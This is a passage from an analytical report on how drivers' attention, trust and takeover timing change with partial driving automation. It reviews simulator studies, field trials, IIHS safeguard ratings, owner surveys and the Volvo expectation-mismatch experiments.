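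Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, found a less clear pattern. They had 34 people drive a simulated Level 3 car through countryside, roadworks and motorway traffic. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses and had no side task. A tablet showed what the car had detected and whether the automation was available. Drivers looked through the windscreen for about the same share of the time whether they or the car was driving, and the small difference was not statistically significant. When the car drove, they looked at the tablet about 60% more and at the speedometer a third as much.

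Afterwards, drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7. Those who reported more trust looked at the tablet more and took longer to first look at the mirror, but they did not look at the road less. Even the evidence for the link with the tablet is weak, because Cai and colleagues tested trust against gaze 78 times and eight results were significant at the usual threshold, when chance alone would produce about four. The tablet also displayed upcoming roadworks and traffic jams, so drivers looking at it may have been checking on the car.

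Having other tasks to do may explain part of the contrast. Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), cited by Cai and colleagues, found that participants who had other tasks directed 41% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75% during manual driving. Together with the gauge-watching experiment, this suggests that trust mostly allows people to look away, and that they do so when there is something else worth looking at.

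Experiments that vary what people are told about the car before the drive give better evidence of cause. In those discussed earlier, a favourable introduction made people look away from the road more, but at Level 2 the effect was small and appeared only when the car steered well.

### Attention over half an hour and over two months

An experiment by Greenlee and colleagues comes closest to showing vigilance decline at Level 2. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), participants drove in a simulator for 40 minutes and pressed a button on the wheel whenever they saw a hazard. On average they did about as well at Level 2 as in manual driving, but their performance fell more over the 40 minutes at Level 2, and they increasingly pressed the button when there was no hazard. The experiment measured button presses rather than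 braking, and people may watch more carefully on real roads, where a mistake could hurt them.

The AAA Foundation's 2023 project also tested attention on real roads. Thirty people who had never used Level 2 each drove one of five cars on two interstates in Utah, both by hand and with the system on, in either order. Every three to five seconds a device on the forearm buzzed, and they pressed a button as fast as they could. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test. The table gives their average reaction times in milliseconds. When parked, they averaged 354 milliseconds.

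| Road | Driving | Before the practice weeks | After them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, busy interstate | By hand | 431 | 419 |
| Straight, busy interstate | Level 2 | 476 | 439 |
| Winding mountain interstate | By hand | 435 | 434 |
| Winding mountain interstate | Level 2 | 483 | 479 |

The AAA Foundation researchers take a slower reaction to mean that driving takes more of the driver's attention. If so, supervising the system at first took more attention than driving without it. With practice, the extra reaction time with the system on fell from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight interstate but hardly changed on the mountain road. They conclude that drivers on the easier road came to pay less attention when the system was on.

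This change took weeks, so it fits growing familiarity better than vigilance decline, which should set in within a drive. It could also mean that supervising became easier with practice, without the drivers watching any less. Tired or bored people also react slowly to a buzz, so the measure cannot fully distinguish them from busy drivers. Brain recordings used to track mental workload and visual engagement showed no significant difference between manual and Level 2 driving or between the two sessions. A researcher was in the car throughout, which probably made the drivers more careful than usual.

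In camera recordings of the commutes in between, drivers showed no more signs of fatigue, such as yawning or heavy eyelids, with the system on than on days when the researchers had told them not to use it. These trips may have been too short for vigilance to decline much, and hardly any field studies follow drivers through hours of uneventful motorway driving.

### When the hands have nothing to do

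People who steer by hand keep moving their eyes between the road just in front of the car and the road further ahead, because steering requires both. When the car steers, their eyes no longer guide the steering. Researchers disagree about whether drivers will then lose track of the road or use the spare capacity to look around more widely. In an experiment by Navarro and colleagues, people whose car steered itself looked further ahead, but steered less steadily when they had to avoid an obstacle.

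Lee and colleagues at the University of Leeds in effect tested the lost link on its own. In a moving simulator, 48 people drove a 30 mph town road in daylight and after dark, sometimes by hand and sometimes with a hands-off Level 2 system. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car did something hazardous or nearly so. Over-trust was unlikely to play much part because the researchers had told everyone that the system would not detect or respond to any hazard. Each drive lasted about nine minutes, so there was also little time for vigilance to decline.

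Drivers looked at the hazards no later with the system on than in manual driving. In one of the six kinds of event, when a pedestrian approached from the left and stopped at the kerb, they looked about half a second sooner. But when a hazard developed, they braked or steered between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds later than in manual driving. Taking their hands off the wheel does not seem to make drivers look away from the road, at least when they know that the car will not help them and have met a hazard a minute earlier.

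The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. With cruise control alone, drivers were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less. With Pilot Assist, they became more disengaged the longer they used it, but the trial does not separate the causes of this increase.

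Losing the steering task does not seem to be enough on its own to make drivers disengage, because the effect took time to appear. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* found little or no difference between the modes when the drivers first got the cars. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged with Pilot Assist as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The delay suggests that drivers had to learn that the car could manage without them. Cruise control alone had no such effect, which suggests that this learning mattered most once they no longer had to steer. Drivers may disengage only when both causes are present, though with ten drivers this is only a reasonable guess.

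Disengagement in this trial is also a poor measure of where drivers were looking. A driver with both hands off the wheel may be watching the road closely, and the researchers did not count looking away by itself as disengagement.

### Repeating the field trial

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) applied the same analysis to 29 people. They divided them into three groups because Volvo had updated the cars' software twice during the study. The last column gives the share of time on motorways and similar roads, with or without the system, that drivers spent on tasks needing eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

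| Group | Software | Training | Distraction with Pilot Assist | Time on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | Original | Stressed conditions of use and limits | Rose in the second fortnight | 13.4% |
| B (10 drivers) | Lane centring dropped out less often | Same as A | Rose in the second fortnight | 11.8% |
| C (9 drivers) | As B, with stronger warnings to hold the wheel | Stressed benefits, with a demonstration | High from the start | 22.6% |

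By the second fortnight, all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Group C might have skipped the learning period because the researchers had presented the system more favourably, just as favourable AutonoDrive materials raised expectations in the American naming experiment. But Group C was also recruited under different rules, and the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, cites the roads it used as a possible reason. Much of the group's extra distraction was holding a phone, and with only nine drivers, one or two people with that habit could have raised the average.

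Comparison with manual driving is a bigger problem for all such trials, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. They tend to do so when the road is easy, which is also when they feel free to do other things. To address this, the AAA Foundation study barred drivers from using the system on one randomly chosen day a week. Drivers texted more with the Level 2 system on than on stretches they chose to drive by hand, but not more than on the days when they couldn't use it. They listened to the radio significantly more with the system on than on those days. Texting also rose over the weeks whether the system was on or not, perhaps because drivers felt more at home in the borrowed car.

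The IIHS trials had no such days, so part of the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving may come from the roads. The roads cannot easily explain why the difference grew over the month, unless drivers also became choosier about when to use the system. The studies had 29 and 30 participants, too few to settle the question, and the AAA study could have missed a modest effect.

### Reminders and lockouts

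A reminder should bring drivers' eyes back to the road if they have lost track of how long they have been looking away. But if they look away because they believe the car can handle the driving, a reminder gives them no reason to change their minds, and they may do only the minimum needed to silence it.

*Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*, a news report on another IIHS study, describes 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. They set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. The drivers learned the timing of the reminders, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. A driver can nudge the wheel without looking up. Bainbridge had noticed a similar problem in plants that made operators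 keep a written log to hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

Among the AAA commuters who got any warnings, the warning rate rose over the six to eight weeks, and those warned most often got nearly two a minute. Some treated the warnings as a nuisance they could stop with light pressure on the wheel. In the Volvo trial, Group C was the most distracted, although its warnings turned red and sounded more urgent the longer drivers ignored them. The groups also differed in training and recruitment, so this result does not show that the stronger warnings failed. Reagan told The Washington Times (2024) that the researchers could not say whether the software had caused the differences between the groups.

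A lockout stops the driver from using the system after repeated warnings. Looking up usually brings no visible reward, because the next hazard that requires it may be 100 hours away. A lockout adds a penalty that arrives within minutes, the loss of the system for the rest of the trip. Autopilot had a lockout during the IIHS study, but drivers could prevent it by nudging the steering wheel, so they mainly learned to nudge. The study does not show what happens when a lockout depends on where the driver is looking.

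IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates how well cars guard against inattention. Under its criteria, a system should give two kinds of alert, such as visual and audible, within 10 seconds of the driver's eyes leaving the road or hands no longer being ready to steer. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind of alert or start slowing the car, and by 35 seconds it should be slowing the car in any case. If the driver ignores all of this, the system should be unavailable for the rest of the drive.

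Of the 14 systems in the first round, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Seven did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, the time a car at 70 mph takes to travel about 470 metres. The table shows the grades most relevant to attention for five of the systems.

| System | Overall | Monitoring the driver | Reminders | Emergency procedures | Shared steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
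| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Good |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Good |

A system's overall grade doesn't reliably show how well it keeps drivers attentive, because the grade also covers matters such as whether the system works with seat belts undone. Ford's system had the best monitoring grade of the 14 systems and a good grade for reminders, but was rated poor overall.

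These ratings are old. In early 2026, IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* table still listed the same 14 systems, none on a car newer than the 2024 model year, and IIHS announced no additions between May and October 2026. The Tesla software tested predated the company's December 2023 recall.

The IIHS ratings measure what cars do, and IIHS has not shown that drivers of higher-rated cars watch the road more. Even a system that meets every timing requirement may let a driver look away for nearly 10 seconds before the first alert. The alert may cut short a long lapse, but it would not help with a hazard the driver must see within 2 seconds.

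### Steering together with the car

If drivers watch the road less partly because their hands are idle, letting them steer a little without switching the system off should help. Some systems allow this, but others stop lane centring as soon as the driver turns the wheel, which makes steering a nuisance.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) uses a survey of 1,260 people to compare owners of cars that allow shared steering (Ford and Nissan) with owners of cars that do not (GM and Tesla). In a video, the owner's car approached a lorry-sized pickup and trailer travelling along the lane line. Compared with GM and Tesla owners, the Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely to say that they would stay hands-free as they passed it, and 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers.

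Most owners of both kinds of car thought that their car allowed shared steering, so their beliefs about that feature are unlikely to explain the difference. They may have formed a habit of steering, or of not steering, from how the car felt to drive. But owners of different makes may differ in other ways, and the survey asked what people would do with their hands, not where they would look.

The Volvo trial provides a little evidence from real roads on whether steering more keeps drivers attentive. Volvo told the researchers that its updates were meant to keep drivers involved by letting them steer more before lane centring cut out. Distraction still rose in Group B and was high from the start in Group C, so the extra steering did not stop drivers from turning to other things.

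## Why drivers choose to do other things

Drivers who do other things usually benefit from them, for example by answering a message or resting after a long day. Boredom and fatigue are involuntary, but picking up a phone is a choice. Partial automation affects that choice by making the other activity easier and its drawbacks harder to notice.

### Why each glance seems free

A car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) covers 150 metres while its driver looks at a message for five seconds. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the driver has to intervene at random moments, on average once in 5,000 miles. That distance contains about 54,000 stretches of 150 metres, so the chance that the driver has to intervene during this glance is about 1 in 54,000.

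A driver who takes 6,000 such glances a year, or about 16 a day, spends just over eight hours a year looking away and can expect one of these events about every nine years. A million such drivers would have about 110,000 a year.

After 1,000 glances, 98% of drivers will have had no such event. After a year, 89% will still have had none, and after five years, 57%. A driver who steers by hand and looks away for five seconds often looks up to find the car off-centre or closer to the one in front, and that small fright discourages them from looking away again. Lane centring and cruise control prevent these small frights, although rare emergencies still happen.

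Not every event ends in a crash, because some drivers look up in time. If one in ten events ended in a crash, each glance would carry a crash risk of about 1 in 540,000. If a crash costs the driver $100,000, each glance costs them 19 cents on average, and plenty of people would pay that to read a message now instead of half an hour later. If the crash costs $1 million once everyone else's losses are included, each glance costs $1.86. These amounts are invented, but they show that a driver can judge the odds correctly and still look away, leaving other people to bear most of the cost.

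The calculation also assumes that drivers look away at random moments, and they probably don't. As noted earlier, they tend to switch the system on when the road is easy, and Cooper et al. suggest that they may do so only when they feel it is safe. If drivers glanced away only when the risk was a tenth of the average, the million drivers would have 11,000 events a year instead of 110,000. But they can choose their moments only by what they can see, so they may look away when a stopped car is hidden behind the van in front.

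### Risk homeostasis

If automation makes looking away from the road seem safer, drivers may do it more often. Risk homeostasis is the strongest version of this idea. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that people in a population are willing to accept.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains the theory by comparing it to a thermostat. Drivers have a target level of risk, like the temperature set on a thermostat, which depends on what they gain and lose by taking risks. If they perceive less risk than their target, they speed up or pay less attention, and if they perceive more, they take more care. Accidents then affect how dangerous the road seems, which in turn affects how they drive. In this theory, a safer car lowers the risk drivers perceive for a while but does not change their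 target.

Supporters point to cases in which drivers offset a safety improvement by driving less carefully. German taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than taxis without them, and their drivers drove less carefully. In New South Wales, cars went about 3 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, serious accidents at first fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend as people found the roads less dangerous than they had feared.

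*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* extends the theory to Levels 1 to 3. In its model, trust in the system lowers the risk the driver perceives, so the driver behaves more riskily until perceived risk again matches the risk they accept. This mechanism is an assumption, and the paper has no data to test it.

According to risk homeostasis theory, actual risk can stay away from the target level only if people consistently misjudge it, as a faulty thermometer would keep a house too hot. A driver who understood the car perfectly would still look away more, but would end up with the risk he or she had accepted, while a driver who over-trusted it would end up with more. The theory therefore predicts some distraction even among drivers whose trust is well calibrated, and explaining the system's limits would not remove it.

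Critics of risk homeostasis theory accept that people respond to danger but deny that the response restores a fixed level of risk. Unlike a thermostat, which measures the temperature, drivers don't know the accident rate and have no way of adjusting to it together. In the United States, road deaths per head fell by about a quarter between 1966 and 1987, although a fixed target should have kept them level. The theory's defenders can reply that the target itself fell, but nobody can measure target risk, which is why Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, calls the theory plausible but untestable. If one driver texts more with lane centring on and another doesn't, defenders can explain both by assuming the drivers have different targets.

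### Behavioural adaptation

A weaker idea, risk compensation, is easier to defend. In Hedlund's words, people "use up" added safety through riskier actions, but they need not use up all of it. The difference between the two ideas is easy to write down:

actual gain in safety = (1 + f) × gain expected if drivers behaved as before

Suppose that lane centring and cruise control would prevent 20 crashes in every 100 if drivers behaved exactly as they did without them. If f is 0, drivers do not change and the systems prevent all 20. If f is −0.5, they prevent 10, and if f is −1, none. If f is −1.5, there are 10 more crashes than without the systems. In risk homeostasis theory, f always returns to −1, while in risk compensation it only has to be below zero.

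In a simulation reported in *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. found that people overcompensated for a change in risk on some driving behaviours, and took this as support for the theory. For those behaviours, f would be below −1. That shows people responding strongly, but lasting overcompensation would not keep risk constant unless other behaviours made up the difference.

Behavioural adaptation is broader still. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios use the OECD definition, which covers any behaviour that may follow a change to roads, vehicles or road users and that the people who made the change did not intend. The behaviour can be good or bad, and it need not involve risk. In the formula, f can take any value.

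The research they summarise on adaptive cruise control shows why the looser definition is useful. Two studies found that drivers using it paid less attention to the road and reacted more slowly to hazards. Another found no significant change in speed or following distance. A fourth found slower reactions in critical situations but no increase in time spent on other tasks. A single value of f for "automation" would not capture these differences.

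Even critics of risk homeostasis expect drivers to adapt somewhat to changes they can feel as they drive, such as better brakes. They expect little adaptation to airbags, which do nothing until a crash. Partial automation is more like better brakes, because drivers feel the car steering whenever it is on. They therefore probably adapt to it at least a little.

### What regular users are comfortable with

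Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems: GM's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot, and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which requires hands on the wheel. Among Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving, such as eating or texting, with the system on than without it.

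These percentages describe an attitude, which could have different explanations. Some of these people may have believed that the car could drive itself, which is over-trust, while others may have known that it couldn't and felt comfortable anyway. A library record of the study by Mueller and colleagues describes the same result as feeling comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road, which could also apply to either group.

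The three groups of owners also differed in gender and age. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT owners were about evenly split. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50. Autopilot owners tended to be younger, with a quarter under 35.

Sex alone cannot account for the gap. If half of the ProPILOT owners were men and 12% of the whole group were comfortable, then at most 24% of the men were, even if none of the women were. An all-male group that answered as these men did would also reach at most 24%, far below the 42% and 53% in the other two groups. Age does not explain the gap well either, because the older Super Cruise owners and the younger Autopilot owners were both much more comfortable than the ProPILOT owners.

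But this reasoning doesn't account for why people chose their car, since someone who likes the idea of letting go of the wheel is more likely to buy a car that allows it. The systems also differ in many ways. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, and its television adverts showed drivers clapping along to a song. ProPILOT has a more modest name and lets the driver steer a little without switching lane centring off. The survey can't separate the effects of these differences. Mueller and colleagues conclude that design seems to contribute to what users believe and do, and warn that the results may not generalise because the owners differ. The survey also left out people who had tried a system and given up on it, so the percentages probably overstate how comfortable owners in general are.

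The survey also found that Super Cruise users were the most likely, and ProPILOT users the least likely, to say that something unsafe to do with the system off was safe to do with it on. This finding bears more directly on risk compensation, which depends on such a change in perceived risk. However, the survey did not check whether people who said so looked away more.

Failures had not put these drivers off. Many said they had suddenly had to take over when the system did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they were not supposed to do. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said that the system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some had confused a brief suspension with a lockout, but the figure suggests that many had ignored repeated warnings. Yet most people approved of reminders, and most said that lockouts would make them feel safer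 once they knew what lockouts were for. Drivers who keep reaching for the phone against their own judgement might well want a lockout, while those who had weighed the risk and accepted it would have little reason to. However, it is easy to approve of a safety feature in a survey.

### Mistakes, knowing misuse and habit

Interviews give a better idea of why people do these things. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users in 2022, each for more than an hour. All had standard Autopilot, and most also had FSD Beta, a test version that drove on city streets. The table shows how many described each kind of behaviour with Autopilot on.

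| Behaviour | People | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Using it outside its operational domain | 48 | Did not know the limits, wanted to test them, or found that it seemed to cope |
| Looking away from the road for long periods | 46 | It had worked reliably for a long time |
| Relying on it when distracted, tired or impaired | 22 | Thought it made driving in that state safer |
| Hands off the wheel for longer than the system allows | 21 | Disliked the reminders, or thought that the car was safe without them |
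| Letting the mind wander, or nodding off | 15 | Long trips, tiredness and trust built up over time |

These are counts of participants who raised a subject, so they do not show how common the behaviour is among owners. The participants were 91% men and mostly early adopters. Tesla had admitted many of them to the test programme because they were prominent fans or had a high safety score. They were probably more enthusiastic than other owners and more willing to test the car's limits.

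Some drivers misused the system because of a mistaken belief, and changed what they did once it was corrected. One participant first used Autopilot on ordinary streets without realising that it was meant for motorways. Another trusted it too much at first, hit some debris on the road, and concluded that drivers do have to pay attention.

Other drivers knew the rule and broke it. One said they took their eyes off the road for a couple of minutes at a time on straight stretches with a long view ahead, and added, "I know you shouldn't do that." Some had defeated the system that checks for hands on the wheel, which has to be deliberate because it requires understanding what the car checks for.

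However, drivers can knowingly break a rule without believing they are taking a risk. A participant who rarely held the wheel explained, "I know that it's safe." This driver knew what the car required but thought it unnecessary. If that belief is wrong, the driver is both over-trusting the car and deliberately misusing it. Drivers like the one described earlier in this report, who understands that the car can miss a stopped vehicle and texts anyway, may be rarer than the number of rule-breakers suggests. Nordhoff and colleagues did not systematically separate deliberate from unintended misuse, so their interviews can't establish how rare such drivers are.

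Both can also play a part in the same decision. One of the 60 Australian drivers whom Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed switched cruise control on when tired because it would probably react faster, but admitted that it was wrong to be driving at all. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios point out that such drivers are not looking for thrills. The task seems easier with the system on, so people attempt it when they would otherwise have stopped. Automation can therefore affect whether people drive, as well as how they drive. Of the Tesla users, 44 said they made more long trips because of Autopilot.

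Habit differs from both because the driver makes no fresh judgement. Another Australian was used to parking sensors and borrowed a son's car that had none. The driver forgot this, reversed as usual, and braked just short of a pole. Over-trust can't explain the near miss, since the car had no system to trust. Similarly, in a study by Miller and Boyle that Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite, drivers who had used lane keeping assistance kept taking longer glances away from the road after they went back to steering by hand. The growing disengagement in the Volvo trials could be habit as easily as growing trust.

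Drivers in the Australian interviews also adapted in both directions. One drove about 10 km/h below the speed limit by hand but set cruise control at the limit. Another kept further back from the car in front to avoid setting off the collision warning. Most interviewees described Level 1 functions, parking aids and warnings, and some had hardly used the systems in their cars. A single researcher did most of the coding. The interviews are good evidence that such adaptations exist, but poor evidence of how often they occur at Level 2.

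Mistakes, deliberate misuse and habit call for different remedies. Instruction can correct a mistake, but a penalty such as a lockout is more likely to change a deliberate choice. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that rewards for safe behaviour have worked better than punishment in workplaces, though it gives no evidence about drivers supervising automation. Habits need to be interrupted as they start, whatever the driver believes. If the wrong remedy fails, drivers may still respond to the right one.

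### Reckless drivers or inviting designs

There is disagreement over whether drivers or the cars cause misuse, and the answer affects whom courts blame after a crash. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute it to conditions that carmakers and regulators create, in which drivers with little training must supervise a system whose workings they can't see, after advertising that presents it as more autonomous than it is. They cite the Tesla interviews as evidence that such conditions, not individual recklessness, cause misuse.

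Based on their interviews, Nordhoff and colleagues describe some of this behaviour as knowing violations and some as misunderstanding or inexperience. One participant, who read emails for 15 to 20 seconds at a time on Autopilot, used to read an entire newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic, so automation did not create the habit. Also, 47% of Super Cruise users were not comfortable treating the car as self-driving, although the car, its name and its adverts were the same for them as for the 53% who were.

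The best evidence that inattention depends on the system comes from people who behaved differently with different systems. The driver who looked away for minutes on straight roads estimated their attention at about 80% of normal with Autopilot and "200%" with FSD Beta, which made mistakes too often for them to relax. Several others gave similar accounts. If recklessness were the whole explanation, these drivers should have been inattentive with both systems. But FSD Beta users were on city streets, and many thought of themselves as testers, so reliability was not the only difference.

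Design can also lead careful drivers to misuse a system by doing what comes easily. Drivers could switch on Autopilot in places it was not meant for, and the car did not correct those who did not know this was wrong. Autopilot's wheel sensor encouraged one-handed driving, because two hands could apply enough force to switch the system off by accident.

Opinion in the industry is divided in much the same way. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Thirty per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought that advertising overstated what the systems can do. Brembo, an Italian brake maker, paid for the survey. The results are specialists' opinions, and most of the respondents had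 probably not studied drivers.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing differences between drivers with differences between systems. Differences between people help explain why one Super Cruise owner looks away and another doesn't. They do much less to explain why owners of one system look away more than owners of another, or why the same person looks away with Autopilot but not with FSD Beta.

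Which question matters more for safety depends on how much of the looking away is done by a small group of drivers. Suppose that 5% of the million drivers glance away three times as often as everyone else, who each take 6,000 glances a year. That reckless minority would account for only about 14% of the events that happen during a glance, so stopping them would leave the other 86%. If instead a few per cent of drivers did nearly all the looking away, catching them would solve most of the problem. The surveys and interviews suggest that the behaviour is fairly widespread among regular users, but self-reports can't measure how concentrated it is.

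## Why drivers take back control too late

A driver who looks up in time can still crash. After seeing a stopped car, the driver has to realise that the system will not brake for it, decide what to do, and move a hand or foot before the car starts to slow or turn. Over-trust could delay any of these steps, but the best experiments suggest that it mostly makes drivers slower to realise that they have to act.

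### About two seconds

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) behind a van. The van changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 120 metres ahead. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 m/s every second, and the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres. The car covers the other 64 metres in about 2.1 seconds. In that time the driver must:

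- notice the car and see that it is not moving
- understand that the system will not deal with it
- decide whether to brake or steer
- move a foot to the brake pedal.

Some of these steps can overlap, since a driver may move a foot towards the pedal while still deciding. If braking starts *t* seconds after the stopped car comes into view, 120 − 30*t* metres remain, and the speed at impact in m/s is:

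v = √(30² − 2 × 8 × (120 − 30t))

| Braking starts after | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 2.1 seconds | The car stops just in time |
| 2.5 seconds | 48 km/h |
| 3.0 seconds | 74 km/h |
| 3.5 seconds | 92 km/h |
| 4.0 seconds | 108 km/h (no braking at all) |

People driving by hand know they must brake themselves, but with the system on, a driver may wait to see whether the car responds. If the other steps take 1.5 seconds, the driver has only 0.6 seconds to wait. Waiting also reveals little, because a system that could brake at 8 m/s² might not start until 2.1 seconds have passed and still stop in time. By the time its failure to brake is clear, it is too late for the driver to stop.

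A system that can brake at no more than 0.25 G, like the cruise control in Itoh's simulator, needs about 184 metres to stop from this speed. Even if it reacted immediately, it would hit the stopped car at about 64 km/h. Its gentle braking would still help an alert driver, who could wait 3.6 seconds instead of 2.1 before braking hard. But the driver might also take it to mean that the system could handle the situation.

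### Crashing while looking at the object

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers who are watching the road will step in when the car does not respond to a hazard. They ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed driving automation. Each person sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h. The XC90 drove almost faultlessly for 30 minutes. Then the lead car swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about 3 seconds before the XC90 would reach it. At 70 km/h, drivers would have had a little under 2 seconds to notice the object and start braking hard to avoid hitting it, much as in the example above.

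| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Did the car brake for the object? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions that the car could drive the whole route itself, but that they should supervise it | None | Yes | 6 steered away, only 1 of them before the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To watch the road | No | 5 hit the bag |
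| 3 | 60 | Half an hour of training, which covered the car's inability to detect objects on the road | To watch the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | No | 16 hit the car or the bag |

In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than 8 seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The reminders largely solved this problem. Between 10 and 15 seconds before reaching the object, drivers in the second and third experiments looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first. Yet 21 of these 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Because the sample is small, the true rate among similar drivers could be from about 19% to 39%.

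The experiments cannot show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because everyone who met an object that the car ignored had also received reminders. No group drove by hand, so nobody knows how many people would have hit a rubbish bag in ordinary driving. Some participants said afterwards that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. Drivers might reason this way much less often on a real motorway.

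An earlier fault did not prevent these crashes. Fifteen minutes into the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. The car then steered back by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, so these six may have learned that it corrects its own mistakes. The rubbish bag was also a different kind of problem, so drivers who had seen the car drift would not necessarily conclude that it couldn't detect a bag.

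### Where the delay arises

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of the same 76 drivers to time each step of their responses. They recorded the first visible sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or a stretch of the neck, and when drivers took the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers could first glimpse the object from a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it. The lead car then hid it until the swerve.

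The table shows when drivers in each group reacted, as the median number of seconds before reaching the object. The trust groups are based on the drivers' own ratings, and the comparison for the rule about holding the wheel uses only the 60 drivers in the third experiment.

| Group | First sign of surprise | Start of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust (26 drivers) | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| High trust (46 drivers) | 7.6 | 1.1 |
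| Free to take hands off the wheel (30 drivers) | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Told to keep hands on the wheel (30 drivers) | 7.5 | 1.3 |

Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, but those with high trust steered 0.8 seconds later. The delay therefore seems to arise after drivers notice the object. In support of this, drivers showed surprise 2 seconds earlier at the inflatable car than at the smaller rubbish bag, but they did not steer detectably sooner. Eight of the 30 drivers who met each object in the third experiment crashed.

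About a third of the 21 people who crashed never took hold of the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Most of those who avoided the object steered around it, as the lead car had done, and only six braked.

In this experiment, drivers who had to hold the wheel steered no sooner than drivers who could let go. Holding it should have saved time if drivers were late because their hands had too far to travel, which the German car industry association, VDA, lists among the concerns about hands-free Level 2 systems. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could let go. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from holding the wheel. Its results are compatible with anything from about 16 fewer crashes per 100 drivers to 29 more.

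When a driver is waiting for the car to act, hand position seems to matter little, though Pipkorn and colleagues limit their conclusion to stationary objects in the lane. If the car suddenly steered the wrong way, a driver with hands on the wheel might still resist by reflex. A rule about holding the wheel might also keep drivers from picking up a phone.

### Expectation mismatch

Victor and colleagues call the problem an "expectation mismatch". The drivers saw the object but expected the car to avoid it, and the car did nothing. The researchers compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One explained, "At first I thought, no it might handle this." According to a follow-up analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed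 in the second and third experiments had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them about its limits.

The drivers' trust ratings fit this account. After the event, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the car to handle the situation. Those who crashed averaged 6.2 and the others 3.8. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 drivers with high trust.

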